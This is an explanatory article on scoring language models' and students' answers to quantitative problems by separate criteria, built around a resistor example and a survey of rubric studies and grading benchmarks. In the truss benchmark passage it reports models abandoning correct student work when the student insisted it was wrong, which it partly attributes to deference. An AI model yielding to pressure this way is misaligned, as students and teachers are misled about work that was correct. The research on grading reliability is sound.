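# Scoring language models' answers to quantitative problems on separate criteria: completeness, method, final answer, arithmetic and units

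## The five criteria and the two kinds of evaluation that use them

Language models now solve quantitative problems in physics, engineering and mathematics, and teachers and researchers also use them to mark such work. Both uses require a decision about what counts as a good answer. A grader can quickly compare the last line with the answer key, or take longer and score five properties, called criteria, separately: whether the answer covers every part of the problem, whether the method is right, and whether the result, the arithmetic and the units are right.

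A small circuit problem shows what the quick way misses. A 12 V source feeds two resistors in series, one of 2 kΩ and one of 4 kΩ. Find (a) the current and (b) the power in the 4 kΩ resistor. Resistances in series add up, so the current is 12 V divided by 6 kΩ, or 2 mA. The power in a resistor is the square of the current times the resistance, P = I²R, which gives (2 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 16 mW. Suppose that five answers come in:

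| Answer | Part (a) | Part (b) |
|---|---|---|
| A | I = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 2 mA | P = I²R = (2 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 16 mW |
| B | I = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 3 mA | P = I²R = (3 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 36 mW |
| C | I = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 2 mA | P = I²R = (2 mA)² × 4 kΩ = 16 W |
| D | I = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 2 mA | P = 2IR = 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 mW |
| E | I = 12 V / 6 kΩ = 2 mA | (nothing) |

A is correct. B sets up the right division, gets 3 instead of 2, and continues correctly from there. C drops the prefix "milli" and is off by a factor of a thousand. D uses a false formula but still gets the right number, because 2I and I² are equal when I is 2. With an 18 V source, the current would be 3 mA and the power 36 mW, but D's formula would give 24. The formula also has the wrong units for power, since current times resistance is a voltage. E stops after part (a).

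A grader who checks only the final answers passes A and D and fails B, C and E alike. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to problems about trusses, the bar frameworks of bridges and roofs, and counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every required quantity right. Marking parts (a) and (b) separately would help a little, because it would distinguish B, which has both wrong, from C and E. But D would still pass, and C and E would still get the same mark, although one needs a reminder about prefixes and the other has left out half the work.

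Answers like D are not rare, at least on hard problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models had written to 79 difficult physics questions. Of these solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of the 154, roughly one in six, contained an error in the reasoning. Some of the 24 may be less serious than D, because the paper counted any false claim in the working as an error, whether or not the result depended on it.

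### One score or several

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging work. An analytic rubric gives each criterion its own score. A holistic score is a single score for the whole answer, given without scoring each criterion separately. Teachers used both long before language models existed. Holistic scoring is attractive because the grader makes one decision instead of five.

Kuwait University's *Scoring Rubric for Student Outcome 1 (SO1)* (2023) shows what that one decision hides. It grades engineering calculation problems on a scale from 0 to 5. A blank page gets 0. A student who identifies only the relevant concepts or equation gets 1, and one who finds the right methodology but leaves the solution largely wrong or unfinished gets 2. Correct initial calculations that do not go far enough get 3. The right methodology with a wrong answer gets 4 if the cause is an arithmetic error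 or improper units. A score of 5 requires correct concepts, methods, answers and units.

On this scale, B and C both get a 4. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the student should practise division or learn the prefixes, and a class average of 4 is no more informative. E fits the description of a 3 quite well. D does not fit any level. Its answers are correct and have the proper units, but the top level also requires correct concepts and methods, and every lower level describes work that falls short of the correct answers. A hurried grader will probably give it a 5. Even a well-made single scale has to assume that faults occur in a certain order, and D, which has correct answers despite a faulty method, does not follow that order.

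*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic and analytic rubrics from a third type, atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a single yes-or-no question. It also separates rubrics for the final response from rubrics for the steps that lead to it. The survey's reason for scoring the steps is "spurious reasoning", in which a model reaches a correct answer by flawed logic, as in D's case.

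Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, found that a finer rubric also made scoring more consistent on a three-part projectile problem from a university physics exam. Four instructors and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored ten handwritten responses with one rubric and ten others with a second. The first rubric already named six skills, but scorers gave each skill one mark from 0 to 3 for the whole response. The second was a checklist with points for particular steps and results in parts (a), (b) and (c). The evidence is limited because there were only twenty responses and each rubric was used on different students' work. Still, the result is plausible. GPT-4o and the instructors agreed best on the strongest and weakest responses and less well on those in between, where a scorer has to weigh partly correct reasoning,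 and a checklist leaves less of that to the scorer's judgment.

### The Georgia Tech criteria

The five criteria of completeness, method, final answer, arithmetic and units come from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 283 solutions by 37 Georgia Tech students to 119 textbook problems and had three language models mark them. Each model received the student's solution, a reference solution (a worked solution that the grader treats as correct) and five questions, one for each criterion. The researchers defined each criterion and explained why they included it.

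Completeness means that the student has answered every part of the problem, whether correctly or not. A solution that reaches the last step and gives a result is complete, so A and B are complete and E is not. Chen and colleagues regard finishing the problem as the minimum requirement for homework. They were also concerned that a model comparing half a solution with the reference may find nothing false in it and mark it correct.

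Method means that the approach is right, regardless of arithmetic errors or typos. A student whose result is wrong may have chosen a good approach or a bad one, and needs to know which. The researchers reason that when the result is right, the student often used a reasonable method. That is often true, but the 24 flawed physics solutions with correct answers are a good argument for scoring the method even when the result is right.

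The final answer criterion is the narrowest, since it concerns only whether the results are correct. One reason for including it is that results are short and a model can easily compare them with the reference. The other is that models tend to give consistent assessments across criteria. A model that has seen a mismatch in the result will tend to be negative elsewhere too, which encourages it to look for the step that went wrong. But if a wrong result lowers the other scores, the five scores are no longer independent, and a student whose only mistake was leaving out a unit prefix may be told that the method was faulty as well.

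The arithmetic criterion covers any calculation error in the solution. Solving a circuit problem correctly requires accurate calculation, and a student learns from having the error pointed out.

The final criterion, units, covers whether the student uses appropriate units for the circuit variables, which the researchers consider part of mastering the basic concepts. They asked the models a stricter question, about the units of all variables throughout the calculation, so a solution that omitted units in the intermediate steps could fail even if the final answer had the right unit.

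These definitions overlap. The final answer overlaps with nearly all the others, because a wrong method, an arithmetic error or a missing unit prefix will usually make it wrong too. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis*, the same group (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) soon shortened the definitions and had the model mark the final answer and arithmetic in a single step, reasoning that a correct final answer often implies there are no arithmetic errors. But a wrong final answer doesn't imply an arithmetic error, since a wrong formula with correct arithmetic also produces one. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the final answer as a criterion and deducts points for five types of error: equation, method, unit, calculation and incomplete solution. It also counts missing steps as incompleteness, which the 2025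 definition did not, so a "completeness" score can measure different things in different studies.

### Solving and grading

A researcher can use the five criteria to test a language model in two roles. In a solver evaluation, the model answers the problem, and a person or a program scores its answer. In a grader evaluation, the model scores someone else's answer, and the researcher compares its verdicts with an expert's. Both produce a percentage for each criterion, often under the same column headings, but one measures how well the model solves problems and the other how well it grades answers.

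Two of the five resistor answers, A and D, have the right final result. If one model wrote all five, it scores 40% as a solver on the final answer criterion. If a second model grades them on that criterion, passing A and D and failing B, C and E, it scores 100% as a grader because every verdict is right. A third model that passes all five agrees with the expert only on A and D, so it scores 40% as a grader. Its score equals the solver's, but its fault is failing to catch wrong results, not producing them.

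The Georgia Tech study is a grader evaluation. Its percentages measure how often a model correctly judged student work on a criterion, not how often the students met that criterion or how often the model would meet it when solving problems itself. For example, GPT-4o's 90.46% for units means that it correctly judged the units in 256 of the 283 student solutions.

GPT-4o did much better at grading circuit problems than at solving them. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark of 102 types of undergraduate circuit problem, with five versions of each. GPT-4o passed 48.04% of the types, where a pass meant a correct final answer on at least three of the five versions. As a grader in the homework study, it was right between 83% and 96% of the time, depending on the criterion. Subtracting one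 figure from the other would not measure the difference, because the two studies used different problems and counted different things. Grading was easier because GPT-4o had the reference solution, so it did not need to read the circuit diagram, which it did badly, or find the result itself.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones solve far more. The two abilities still come apart. Apostolakis and colleagues tested thirteen models on the same 200 truss problems in both roles. As solvers the models ranged from 64.5% to 97.0%. As judges they received, in one of the tests, a correct student solution along with a message from the student insisting that it was wrong, and had to confirm the work. The ranking changed a good deal:

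| Model | Problems solved | Correct student work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol came second as a solver and seventh at this kind of judging, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest solver of the thirteen, confirmed more solutions than it could produce. Part of the difference between models must come from deference to an insistent student rather than skill at marking, but the study did not include a run with a neutral question to separate the two. Every model did well when the student's work did contain a planted error and the student only asked whether it was correct. Even GPT-5.6 Luna noticed the error and named the faulty step in 91.4% of the solutions with a mistake in the moment equation,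 though that mistake was always in the first step, which made it easier to locate.

Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, had models calculate monitor units, the radiotherapy machine setting that fixes how much radiation a beam delivers, and also check a colleague's result for the same kind of calculation. Some of these calculations need a correction for the weakening of the beam with distance. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it was shown 20 results from a colleague who had left the correction out, but not the colleague's working, it accepted 6 of them. Nusrat calls this test exploratory, and 20 cases are not many. Even so, a department that had looked only at the model's own calculations would have had no warning that it could miss this error in a colleague's result.

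A model can also correctly assess a solution to a problem it failed to solve. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes the link between solving mathematics problems and finding the first wrong step in a solution as strong but incomplete. In some of its examples, a model failed to solve the problem but correctly judged a given solution to be free of error.

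Code can compare 16 mW with a reference value, but it cannot easily decide whether a page of derivation uses a sound method. Researchers evaluating solvers therefore often use a model judge, a language model that assigns the rubric scores, so language models fill both roles. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for 18 models on physics problems at the level of the student Olympiads. They reported an outcome score, for the final result alone, and a process score, for which the judge splits the working into key steps and gives each step 1, 0.5 or 0. Every model scored higher on process than on outcome. Grok-4.2 had the best outcome score (33.7%, with 47.6% for process), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best process score (49.6%, with 28.1% for outcome).

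Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three model judges whose marks Xu and colleagues averaged, which could have favoured it, though not necessarily. To check the judges, the researchers had human experts grade 800 of the responses, with a second expert independently grading 400 of them. This check is a grader evaluation within a solver evaluation. Without one, readers can't tell how much of a process score reflects the solver's work and how much reflects the judges' marking.

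## Choosing the criteria and writing them down

The Georgia Tech criteria suit circuit homework. A course on bridges or radiotherapy has its own typical mistakes, and whoever writes the rubric must decide which of them deserve a separate score. The work falls into five steps:

1. List the ways in which answers to these problems go wrong, using old exams or a first batch of model answers.
2. Turn a failure into a criterion only if a grader can see evidence of it in the written answer.
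3. Write down what meets the criterion and what does not, including things that look like faults but should cost nothing.
4. Fix the levels and say what separates one from the next.
5. Add an example at each level.

None of the studies below tests the whole procedure, though several give evidence for single steps.

A list of failures should name causes, such as "used the source voltage for one resistor", because different mistakes can lead to the same wrong number. In the resistor problem, answer B reached 36 mW through a slip in division, when the student divided 12 by 6 and got 3. Another student who doesn't understand that resistors in series share the voltage might put all 12 V across the 4 kΩ resistor and calculate (12 V)² / 4 kΩ, which is also 36 mW.

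### What a grader can see

Physics education researchers dealt with the second step well before language models could solve such problems. Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing student written problem solutions*, describe the Minnesota Assessment of Problem Solving (MAPS), a rubric for any topic in introductory physics. It has five categories:

- Useful Description: how the solver organises the information in the problem, for instance in a sketch.
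- Physics Approach: the choice of principles, such as conservation of energy.
- Specific Application of Physics: how the solver applies those principles to the situation at hand.
- Mathematical Procedures: the algebra and calculus.
- Logical Progression: whether the solution moves coherently towards its goal.

Raters score each category from 0 to 5. A 5 means the work is complete and appropriate, and a 4 allows minor errors. Lower scores mean that more is missing or wrong, down to 1 for work that is entirely inappropriate. A 0 means the solution includes no work in that category, although the problem required it. In trials, raters felt that a shorter scale did not distinguish solutions well enough.

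Docktor and colleagues left planning and revising out of their criteria, although experts do both, because students rarely write them down unless told to. For steps that a student may have done mentally, they added the code "not applicable (solver)", which they call "a statement of ignorance on the part of the rater". A rater uses it when, for example, a student draws no force diagram but writes the correct force equations. A second code, "not applicable (problem)", covers anything the problem did not require. Model judges need such codes too, because otherwise they have to give a low or high score to something that isn't in the answer.

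The researchers had eight students solve problems and explain their thinking, to find out how much reasoning was missing from the written work. Half of the 549 statements they coded matched one of the five categories. One researcher then scored the written solutions twice, first without the recorded explanations and then with them. Nearly all the scores stayed the same. One student's faulty reasoning did not show on paper, which made one score a point too high, and three students received a "not applicable (solver)" where their explanation would have earned a 5. The result supports scoring reasoning from written solutions, although the eight students were a small and rather able group, most of them with an A in the course.

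The researchers also compared MAPS scores with the grades that teaching assistants had given to 918 exam solutions without knowing the rubric. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. This excludes 99 solutions that got 0% or 100% from both; with them, it is 0.87. So the total score ranks students much as experienced graders do. This is weaker evidence for the five separate categories, because a good holistic score would also correlate with the grades.

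MAPS has no category for the final answer or for units. In one published example, a student moved a 2 from the denominator to the numerator, which changes a value by a factor of four, and lost one point out of five in Mathematical Procedures. In another, a student calculated a time in metres per second, which contributed to a lower score for Logical Progression. These omissions make sense for a research tool that measures how expert the reasoning is, a purpose Docktor and colleagues distinguish from grading. Rodenhausen and Moore designed the eight-criterion rubric in *Reliability and Validity of an Introductory Physics Problem-Solving Grading Rubric* for instructors to use in assigning grades and for students to use as a guide.

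A rubric can also include the final answer as a criterion but give it no points. Oregon State University's *Challenge Homework Grading Guidelines and Rubric* (2025) has a "Correct Answer" category with a maximum of zero points, to emphasise that reasoning matters more. But right and wrong answers both get 0, so readers can't tell them apart from the scores. A researcher who wants to give the final answer no weight should still record whether it was correct.

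### Three sets of criteria

Chen and colleagues chose the five Georgia Tech criteria for homework feedback and thought they were the first to use them to evaluate language models on circuit homework. Two later datasets, both from 2026, divide the scoring differently.

EDU-CIRCUIT-HW, by Sun and colleagues, contains 1,334 handwritten solutions by 29 students to 62 textbook problems in circuit analysis. It is meant for evaluating graders, so an expert marked each solution using five error codes. An equation error is an incorrect or inapplicable equation, a method error is flawed problem-solving logic, and a calculation error is wrong arithmetic with a correct equation. The other two codes are for missing or incorrect units and for incomplete solutions.

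The Georgia Tech criterion of method thus becomes two codes. A student who chooses the right plan, such as adding up the currents at a node, but gives one current the wrong sign needs different advice from a student who had no plan. MAPS separates choosing a principle from applying it for much the same reason. The two codes are not always easy to tell apart, though. The student who put 12 V across the 4 kΩ resistor used a true equation, P = V²/R, with the wrong voltage. "Inapplicable equation" and "flawed logic" both describe that mistake, so two careful graders could easily choose different codes.

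EDU-CIRCUIT-HW has no code for the final answer. Graders start from full marks and deduct points for errors, and since every wrong result has a cause, they can deduct for the cause rather than the result. If the grader misses the cause, the wrong result loses no points, which is a real risk when the grader is a language model. Keeping the final answer as a criterion provides a simple check for missed errors. If a solution fails only that criterion, somebody should look at it again.

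*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) evaluates language models as solvers, using 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight. Engineers solve problems of this kind when they design heat shields (thermal protection systems, or TPS). All 420 can be solved with formulas, without simulation. The easiest 170 need a single substitution, while the hardest 50 need iteration or coupled equations. The researchers had 13 models solve the problems and used a model to score the working.

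The researchers based their criteria on the checks a senior engineer would make before trusting a junior colleague's calculation. The eight criteria are formula selection, parameter identification, unit consistency, calculation accuracy, physical plausibility, justification of assumptions, interpretation of the result and clarity of presentation. The judge scores each one 0 if it is absent or incorrect, 1 if partially correct and 2 if fully correct. The researchers score the final number and its unit separately.

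The list is long because a wrong heat-shield calculation often looks reasonable. An engineer may do the algebra correctly but use perfect-gas formulas at Mach 22, where air no longer behaves like a perfect gas. The physical plausibility criterion is meant to catch such errors, and it also applies to simpler problems. A 12 V source that delivers 2 mA supplies 24 mW in total, so a grader can tell without a reference solution that answer C's 16 W in one resistor is wrong.

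The last two dimensions are less convincing as criteria for language models than they would be for students, because models tend to write tidy, well-explained answers whether or not the physics is right. Together they make up a fifth of the process score.

The table shows where each kind of failure ends up in the three sets:

| Failure | Georgia Tech | EDU-CIRCUIT-HW | TPS-CalcBench |
|---|---|---|---|
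| A part is missing | Completeness | Incomplete solution | None of the eight; lowers the outcome score |
| Wrong plan | Method | Method | Formula selection |
| Right plan, wrong equation | Method | Equation | Formula selection |
| Misread value from the problem | No separate criterion | Depends on the problem's rubric | Parameter identification |
| Arithmetic slip | Arithmetic | Calculation | Calculation accuracy |
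| Wrong unit | Units | Unit | Unit consistency, plus a separate check of the final unit |
| Wrong final result | Final answer | No code | Separate outcome score |
| Impossible result | No separate criterion | No code | Physical plausibility |

The best choice among the three sets depends on the purpose. The Georgia Tech set is useful for homework feedback because students understand each criterion immediately. Physical plausibility is worth adding where unreasonable assumptions are the main danger, as in engineering design.

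A rubric can also have too few rows. If a single row for the answer covers correctness, units and significant figures, then 36 mW, 16 W and 16.0000 mW would all lose points on that row in the resistor problem. The first has the wrong number, the second has the wrong unit, and the third has more digits than the data justify. A student who gets a low score has to guess which error caused it, and a researcher who averages the row over a hundred answers cannot recover the cause. If one answer could satisfy half of a criterion and fail the other half, the criterion should probably be split in two.

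### General criteria, specific rules

MAPS and TPS-CalcBench describe their criteria in general terms that fit any problem in their field, so a researcher can compare scores across problems and a teacher writes the rubric only once. However, the grader must decide what counts as a "minor" error. Docktor and colleagues accept this because an error that is minor at the start of a school course may be major at the end of a university course. They distinguish this kind of rubric from a checklist, which records whether particular items are present and does not always require an expert to use it.

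Sun and colleagues combine the two. The five codes are the same for all 62 problems, but each problem has its own rules under each code. One problem concerns a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The student has to find the forced response, the part of the voltage that the source itself drives, for three different source voltages. These are some of the rules, which come with examples of the error:

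| Code | Error | Example | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Finds only the natural response, which the circuit would show without a source | No term for the source | 0.01 |
| Equation | Wrong coefficient in the circuit's differential equation | R/C instead of R/L | 0.01 |
| Calculation | Wrong numerical value for a coefficient | 1/LC = 1,200 instead of 12,000 | 0.01 |
| Unit | Missing or incorrect unit on the final voltage | No "V" after the result | 0.01 |
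| Incomplete | One of the three cases is missing | Only (a) and (b) | 0.05 |

Rules this detailed separate equation errors from calculation errors fairly clearly. A wrong symbol counts as an equation error and a wrong number as a calculation error. Writing such rules for 62 problems is a lot of work, but it settles in advance many disputes that a general definition leaves open.

A grader given specific rules may deduct points for every departure from the reference solution. Sun and colleagues therefore also tell the model not to deduct points for an unsimplified fraction, for 3.3 instead of 10/3, or for a current in milliamperes where the reference has amperes, as long as the values agree. The model must also ignore crossed-out work and accept any valid method that leads to the correct result. A list like this is easiest to write after a trial run, using the answers that the grader wrongly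 failed.

Levels need the same care. At Oregon State University, "exceeds expectations" and "meets expectations" are both worth two points, so graders spend time on a distinction that doesn't affect the score. A model can also misapply a deduction rule. In a sample report from Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, deducted 0.04 for a wrong term in the differential equation, although the rule it cited allows only 0.01. The maximum for all equation errors together is 0.04. It is safer to have the model name the rule and a program look up the deduction.

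### Coarse and fine criteria

The exam study by Tang and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on how detailed a rubric should be. The problem described a stone thrown from the roof of a 40 m high library at 20 m/s, 30 degrees above the horizontal. Students had to find (a) how long it stays in the air, (b) its velocity on landing and (c) whether it lands in a pool that starts 50 m away. The four instructors wrote both rubrics and practised on other responses before each round. The six skills in the first round were worth 18 points. The checklist in the second round was worth 20 points, split into small amounts such as one point for using the vertical equation of motion in part (a).

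Tang and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V stands for variance. V(raters) is large if some raters are stricter than others overall, and V(rest) is large if they disagree about particular responses. An ICC of 1 means that all raters gave each response the same score. When the ICC is near 0, a score depends more on who gave it than on the response. The formula describes a single rater's score. The version for the average of several raters divides V(raters) and V(rest) by the number of raters, which gives a higher ICC. Tang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.88 and describe it as the reliability of the average. However, the first-round scores they print give 0.88 for a single instructor and 0.97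 for the average of four.

| ICC | Six skills (round one) | Checklist (round two) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score, instructors only | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Total score, with GPT-4o as a fifth rater | 0.89 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Mid-level responses, instructors only | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Mid-level responses, with GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics or calculation criterion, instructors only | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics or calculation criterion, with GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.43–0.46 |

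The ranges in the last column cover four settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is.

Agreement of 0.41 on "mathematical procedures" is surprisingly low, since one would expect physics instructors to agree on whether the mathematics is right. The wording partly explains this, because the row covers both clarity and correctness. The top mark required clearly written work without mathematical errors, and the next mark was for mostly clear work with one or more errors. An untidy solution without errors fits neither description, so one instructor may reward the correct mathematics while another deducts marks for untidiness. The checklist asked only whether the student had solved the quadratic equation and whether the numerical calculations were correct. Agreement rose to 0.60, but this was still the lowest value of the six.

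Naming the exact evidence to look for seems to help more. In round one, the instructors judged whether the student had clearly identified the principles behind the solution, and the ICC was 0.44. In round two, they checked whether the student had recognised, for instance, that the vertical acceleration is g and the horizontal acceleration is zero, and the ICC was 0.94. Tang and colleagues point out that the two items don't test quite the same skill, so the comparison is only suggestive.

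The rise from 0.88 to 0.94 needs the same caution, because the responses in the second round may have been easier to score. All four instructors gave full marks to three of those ten responses, but to only one in the first round. With these four responses excluded, the instructors' agreement still improved modestly, though only 16 responses remain. The standard deviation of their scores for a response averaged about 1.8 points out of 18 in round one and 1.5 out of 20 in round two.

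The figures for mid-level responses are even weaker. Round one had only three such responses, and their totals were similar by definition, which makes V(responses) small and lowers the ICC even if the raters disagree no more than usual. In points, the instructors disagreed most about one of the two weakest responses, which they scored 7, 5, 6 and 1.

A single coefficient can also hide one rater whose scores are far off. In some runs of round two, the researchers showed GPT-4o an example response with full marks, along with the instructors' scores for it. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o then gave an average of 3 points to a response that the instructors had given 14.5, and 13.25 points to one that they had given 6.75. The ICC for all five raters was still 0.80, conventionally "good", although the ICC for mid-level responses was 0.07. Individual scores can reveal errors that the coefficient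 misses, including those of instructors, one of whom gave a student 20 points out of 18 in round one.

The failed example also supports the fifth step of the procedure. Tang and colleagues suspect that a perfect response led the model to look for complete correctness and judge partial credit less well. They recommend examples across the range of performance. Zheng and colleagues gave their judge one example for each of the three levels of every dimension, but did not test the judge without examples.

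*Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) found a limit to how much detail a model could handle at once. The researchers had GPT-4-32k, an OpenAI model from 2023, grade the work of 252 students at ETH Zurich. The first problem had five parts and 22 rubric items. When the model received all 22 items at once, it often left some out or awarded more points than an item was worth. The researchers had to repeat the grading so often that they dropped this method for the rest of the exam. The model failed far less often when it gave one score for each part. When they asked for only one score for the whole problem, it graded the parts anyway and then added them up wrongly. In one run it gave 2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 points, which makes 11, and reported 11.5.

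When the fine rubric produced a complete result, its scores agreed with the teaching assistants' at least as well as those from the coarser methods. R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, was 0.58 for grading by item, 0.56 by part and 0.43 for the whole problem. These figures don't isolate the effect of finer criteria, because the model had the rubric when grading by item but a sample solution in the other two cases. Errors in reading the handwriting also lowered all three values.

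Current models are unlikely to lose track of 22 items or add five numbers wrongly, but another finding may be less outdated. The model's scores for different items were much more alike than the assistants' scores, as if it had applied one overall judgment of the solution to every row. Chen and colleagues relied on a similar tendency when they included the final answer as a criterion. If this tendency is strong, a rubric with 22 rows yields far less information than 22 independent scores would.

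Kortemeyer and colleagues suggested keeping the fine rubric but applying it to one part of the problem at a time, which takes four or five times as many requests to the model. This fits Tang and colleagues' result, since their checklist was also divided by part. Scoring each part separately is a sensible default for long problems, and a program can add up the scores.

### A rubric for the resistor problem

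For the resistor problem, the five Georgia Tech criteria are enough. Each part needs only one formula, so there is little reason to score the equation separately from the method. The grader judges each part separately and marks every criterion "yes" or "no". Two levels are enough because the parts are short, but a longer derivation would need at least one level in between.

| Criterion | "Yes" if | Not a fault | Example of "yes" | Example of "no" |
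|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The part ends in a stated result, right or wrong | Missing intermediate steps | B (b): 36 mW | E (b): nothing |
| Method | (a) Source voltage divided by total resistance; (b) a true power formula with the current or voltage of the 4 kΩ resistor | Another valid route, such as V²/R with 8 V; arithmetic slips | B (b): (3 mA)² × 4 kΩ | D (b): 2IR |
| Final answer | (a) 2 mA; (b) 16 mW | Equal values, such as 0.016 W | D (b): 16 mW | B (a): 3 mA |
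| Arithmetic | The number follows from the expression the student wrote | A wrong formula; a lost prefix, which counts under units | D (b): 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 | B (a): 12 / 6 = 3 |
| Units | The result has a unit of current or power with the right prefix | Missing units in earlier lines | A (b): 16 mW | C (b): 16 W |

Some entries settle cases that the definitions leave open. Answer C's lost "milli" makes the result wrong by a factor of a thousand, but it counts as a units error rather than an arithmetic error because the student multiplied correctly and needs feedback on prefixes. The units criterion is narrower than the one at Georgia Tech, which covered every variable in the calculation. Answer D would fail the Georgia Tech criterion because 2IR is a voltage, but here that mistake already counts under method.

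If a part is missing, the grader marks completeness "no" and writes "no work" for the other four criteria. This rule uses the distinction in MAPS between a lack of evidence and evidence of a fault. A model judge should also copy the line it bases each "no" on, as Sun and colleagues require for deductions, so that a teacher can check the verdict quickly.

With this rubric, the five answers receive these marks for parts (a) and (b):

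| Answer | Completeness | Method | Final answer | Arithmetic | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| B | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no | no, yes | yes, yes |
| C | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no |
| D | yes, yes | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| E | yes, no | yes, no work | yes, no work | yes, no work | yes, no work |

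No two rows are the same, so a teacher can tell from the marks alone what each student should practise. But the number of "no" marks is a poor guide to how much went wrong. B has three because of a single wrong division and C has two because of one lost prefix, while D, who does not know the formula, has only one.

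## Charging linked errors fairly

A teacher who deducts a point for every "no" takes three points from B for one slip in division but only one from D for using a wrong formula. To avoid this, a grader has to know which criteria can fail on their own and which fail because of an earlier error.

### Faults that can occur alone

A grader judges method and arithmetic from different evidence. The grader has to understand the circuit to tell whether 12 V / 6 kΩ is the right expression for the current, but needs only the line itself to see that 12 / 6 is not 3.

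An answer can be right on method and wrong on arithmetic, or the reverse. A gets both right, B fails only on arithmetic and D fails only on method. A student who wrote 2 × 2 × 4 = 18 would fail on both. The grader checks units in a similar way, by comparing the unit of the result with the units in the expression. C's formula and multiplication are right, but C wrote watts, and milliamperes squared times kilohms gives milliwatts.

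Counts that mix different kinds of error are hard to use. In *A Thematic Analysis of A-level Physics Examiner Reports on Gravity*, McInerney (2026) coded what examiners at six British exam boards wrote about 137 questions. In questions on orbits, 27 of the 53 coded comments were about mathematical errors, about twice as many as were about gaps in understanding. But "mathematical error" included choosing the wrong equation, making slips in algebra, giving the wrong number of significant figures and not converting kilometres to metres.

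The final answer is not independent in this way. If a student's solution is complete, copies the given values correctly, and has the right method, arithmetic and units, its final answer must be right. But a solution can reach the right final answer without meeting all of these conditions, as D shows.

A grader can score arithmetic separately from method only if the student shows the working. Suppose B had written just "3 mA" and "36 mW". The slip in division could have produced these results, but so could overlooking the 2 kΩ resistor, since 12 V / 4 kΩ is also 3 mA and leads to the same 36 mW. In that case, the grader should mark the final answers wrong and record method and arithmetic as "not observed".

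A wrong unit can also come from another error. Suppose that D had written 16 V instead of 16 mW. The unit would be wrong for a power, but current times resistance is a voltage, so D would have tracked the units correctly through a false formula. The grader should penalize the formula and not deduct anything under the units criterion. A result with the wrong kind of unit is a reason to check the formula.

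### How exam boards divide the marks

Exam boards had to solve these problems long before language models could grade anything. Pearson's *General Marking Guidance*, for the Edexcel mathematics exams that many English students take at 18, has three types of mark:

| Mark | What earns it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| M (method) | Knowing a method and attempting to apply it | Nothing |
| A (accuracy) | An accurate result | The M mark for the method behind it |
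| B (independent) | An accurate result, whatever the method | Nothing |

Some marks are also labelled "follow through" (ft), which means that a student can earn them with correct work on an earlier wrong value. AQA (2024), another English board, uses the same label in its mathematics exams for 16-year-olds. Physicists and engineers usually call this rule "error carried forward". Pearson also has labels that rule out follow through. "Correct answer only" (cao) requires the true value, and "correct solution only" (cso) requires the whole question part to be free of errors.

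Most importantly, A marks in this system depend on M marks. The International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics* (2019), a set of specimen papers for a school-leaving diploma taught in many countries, tells examiners that a student who loses the method (M) mark generally can't get the accuracy (A) mark that follows it. Examiners must check all the working even when the answer is correct. The diploma also has R marks for clear reasoning.

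Suppose that an examiner gives each part of the resistor problem one M mark and one A mark, and insists on correct units. The five answers would then receive these marks:

| Answer | (a) M | (a) A | (b) M | (b) A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (follow through) |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong unit) |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B and C each lose one mark for one slip, which seems fair. D loses both marks in part (b), although 16 mW is correct, because the number does not come from a valid method. But D's row is now the same as E's, so a reader can't tell from the marks that D believes a false formula and E wrote nothing.

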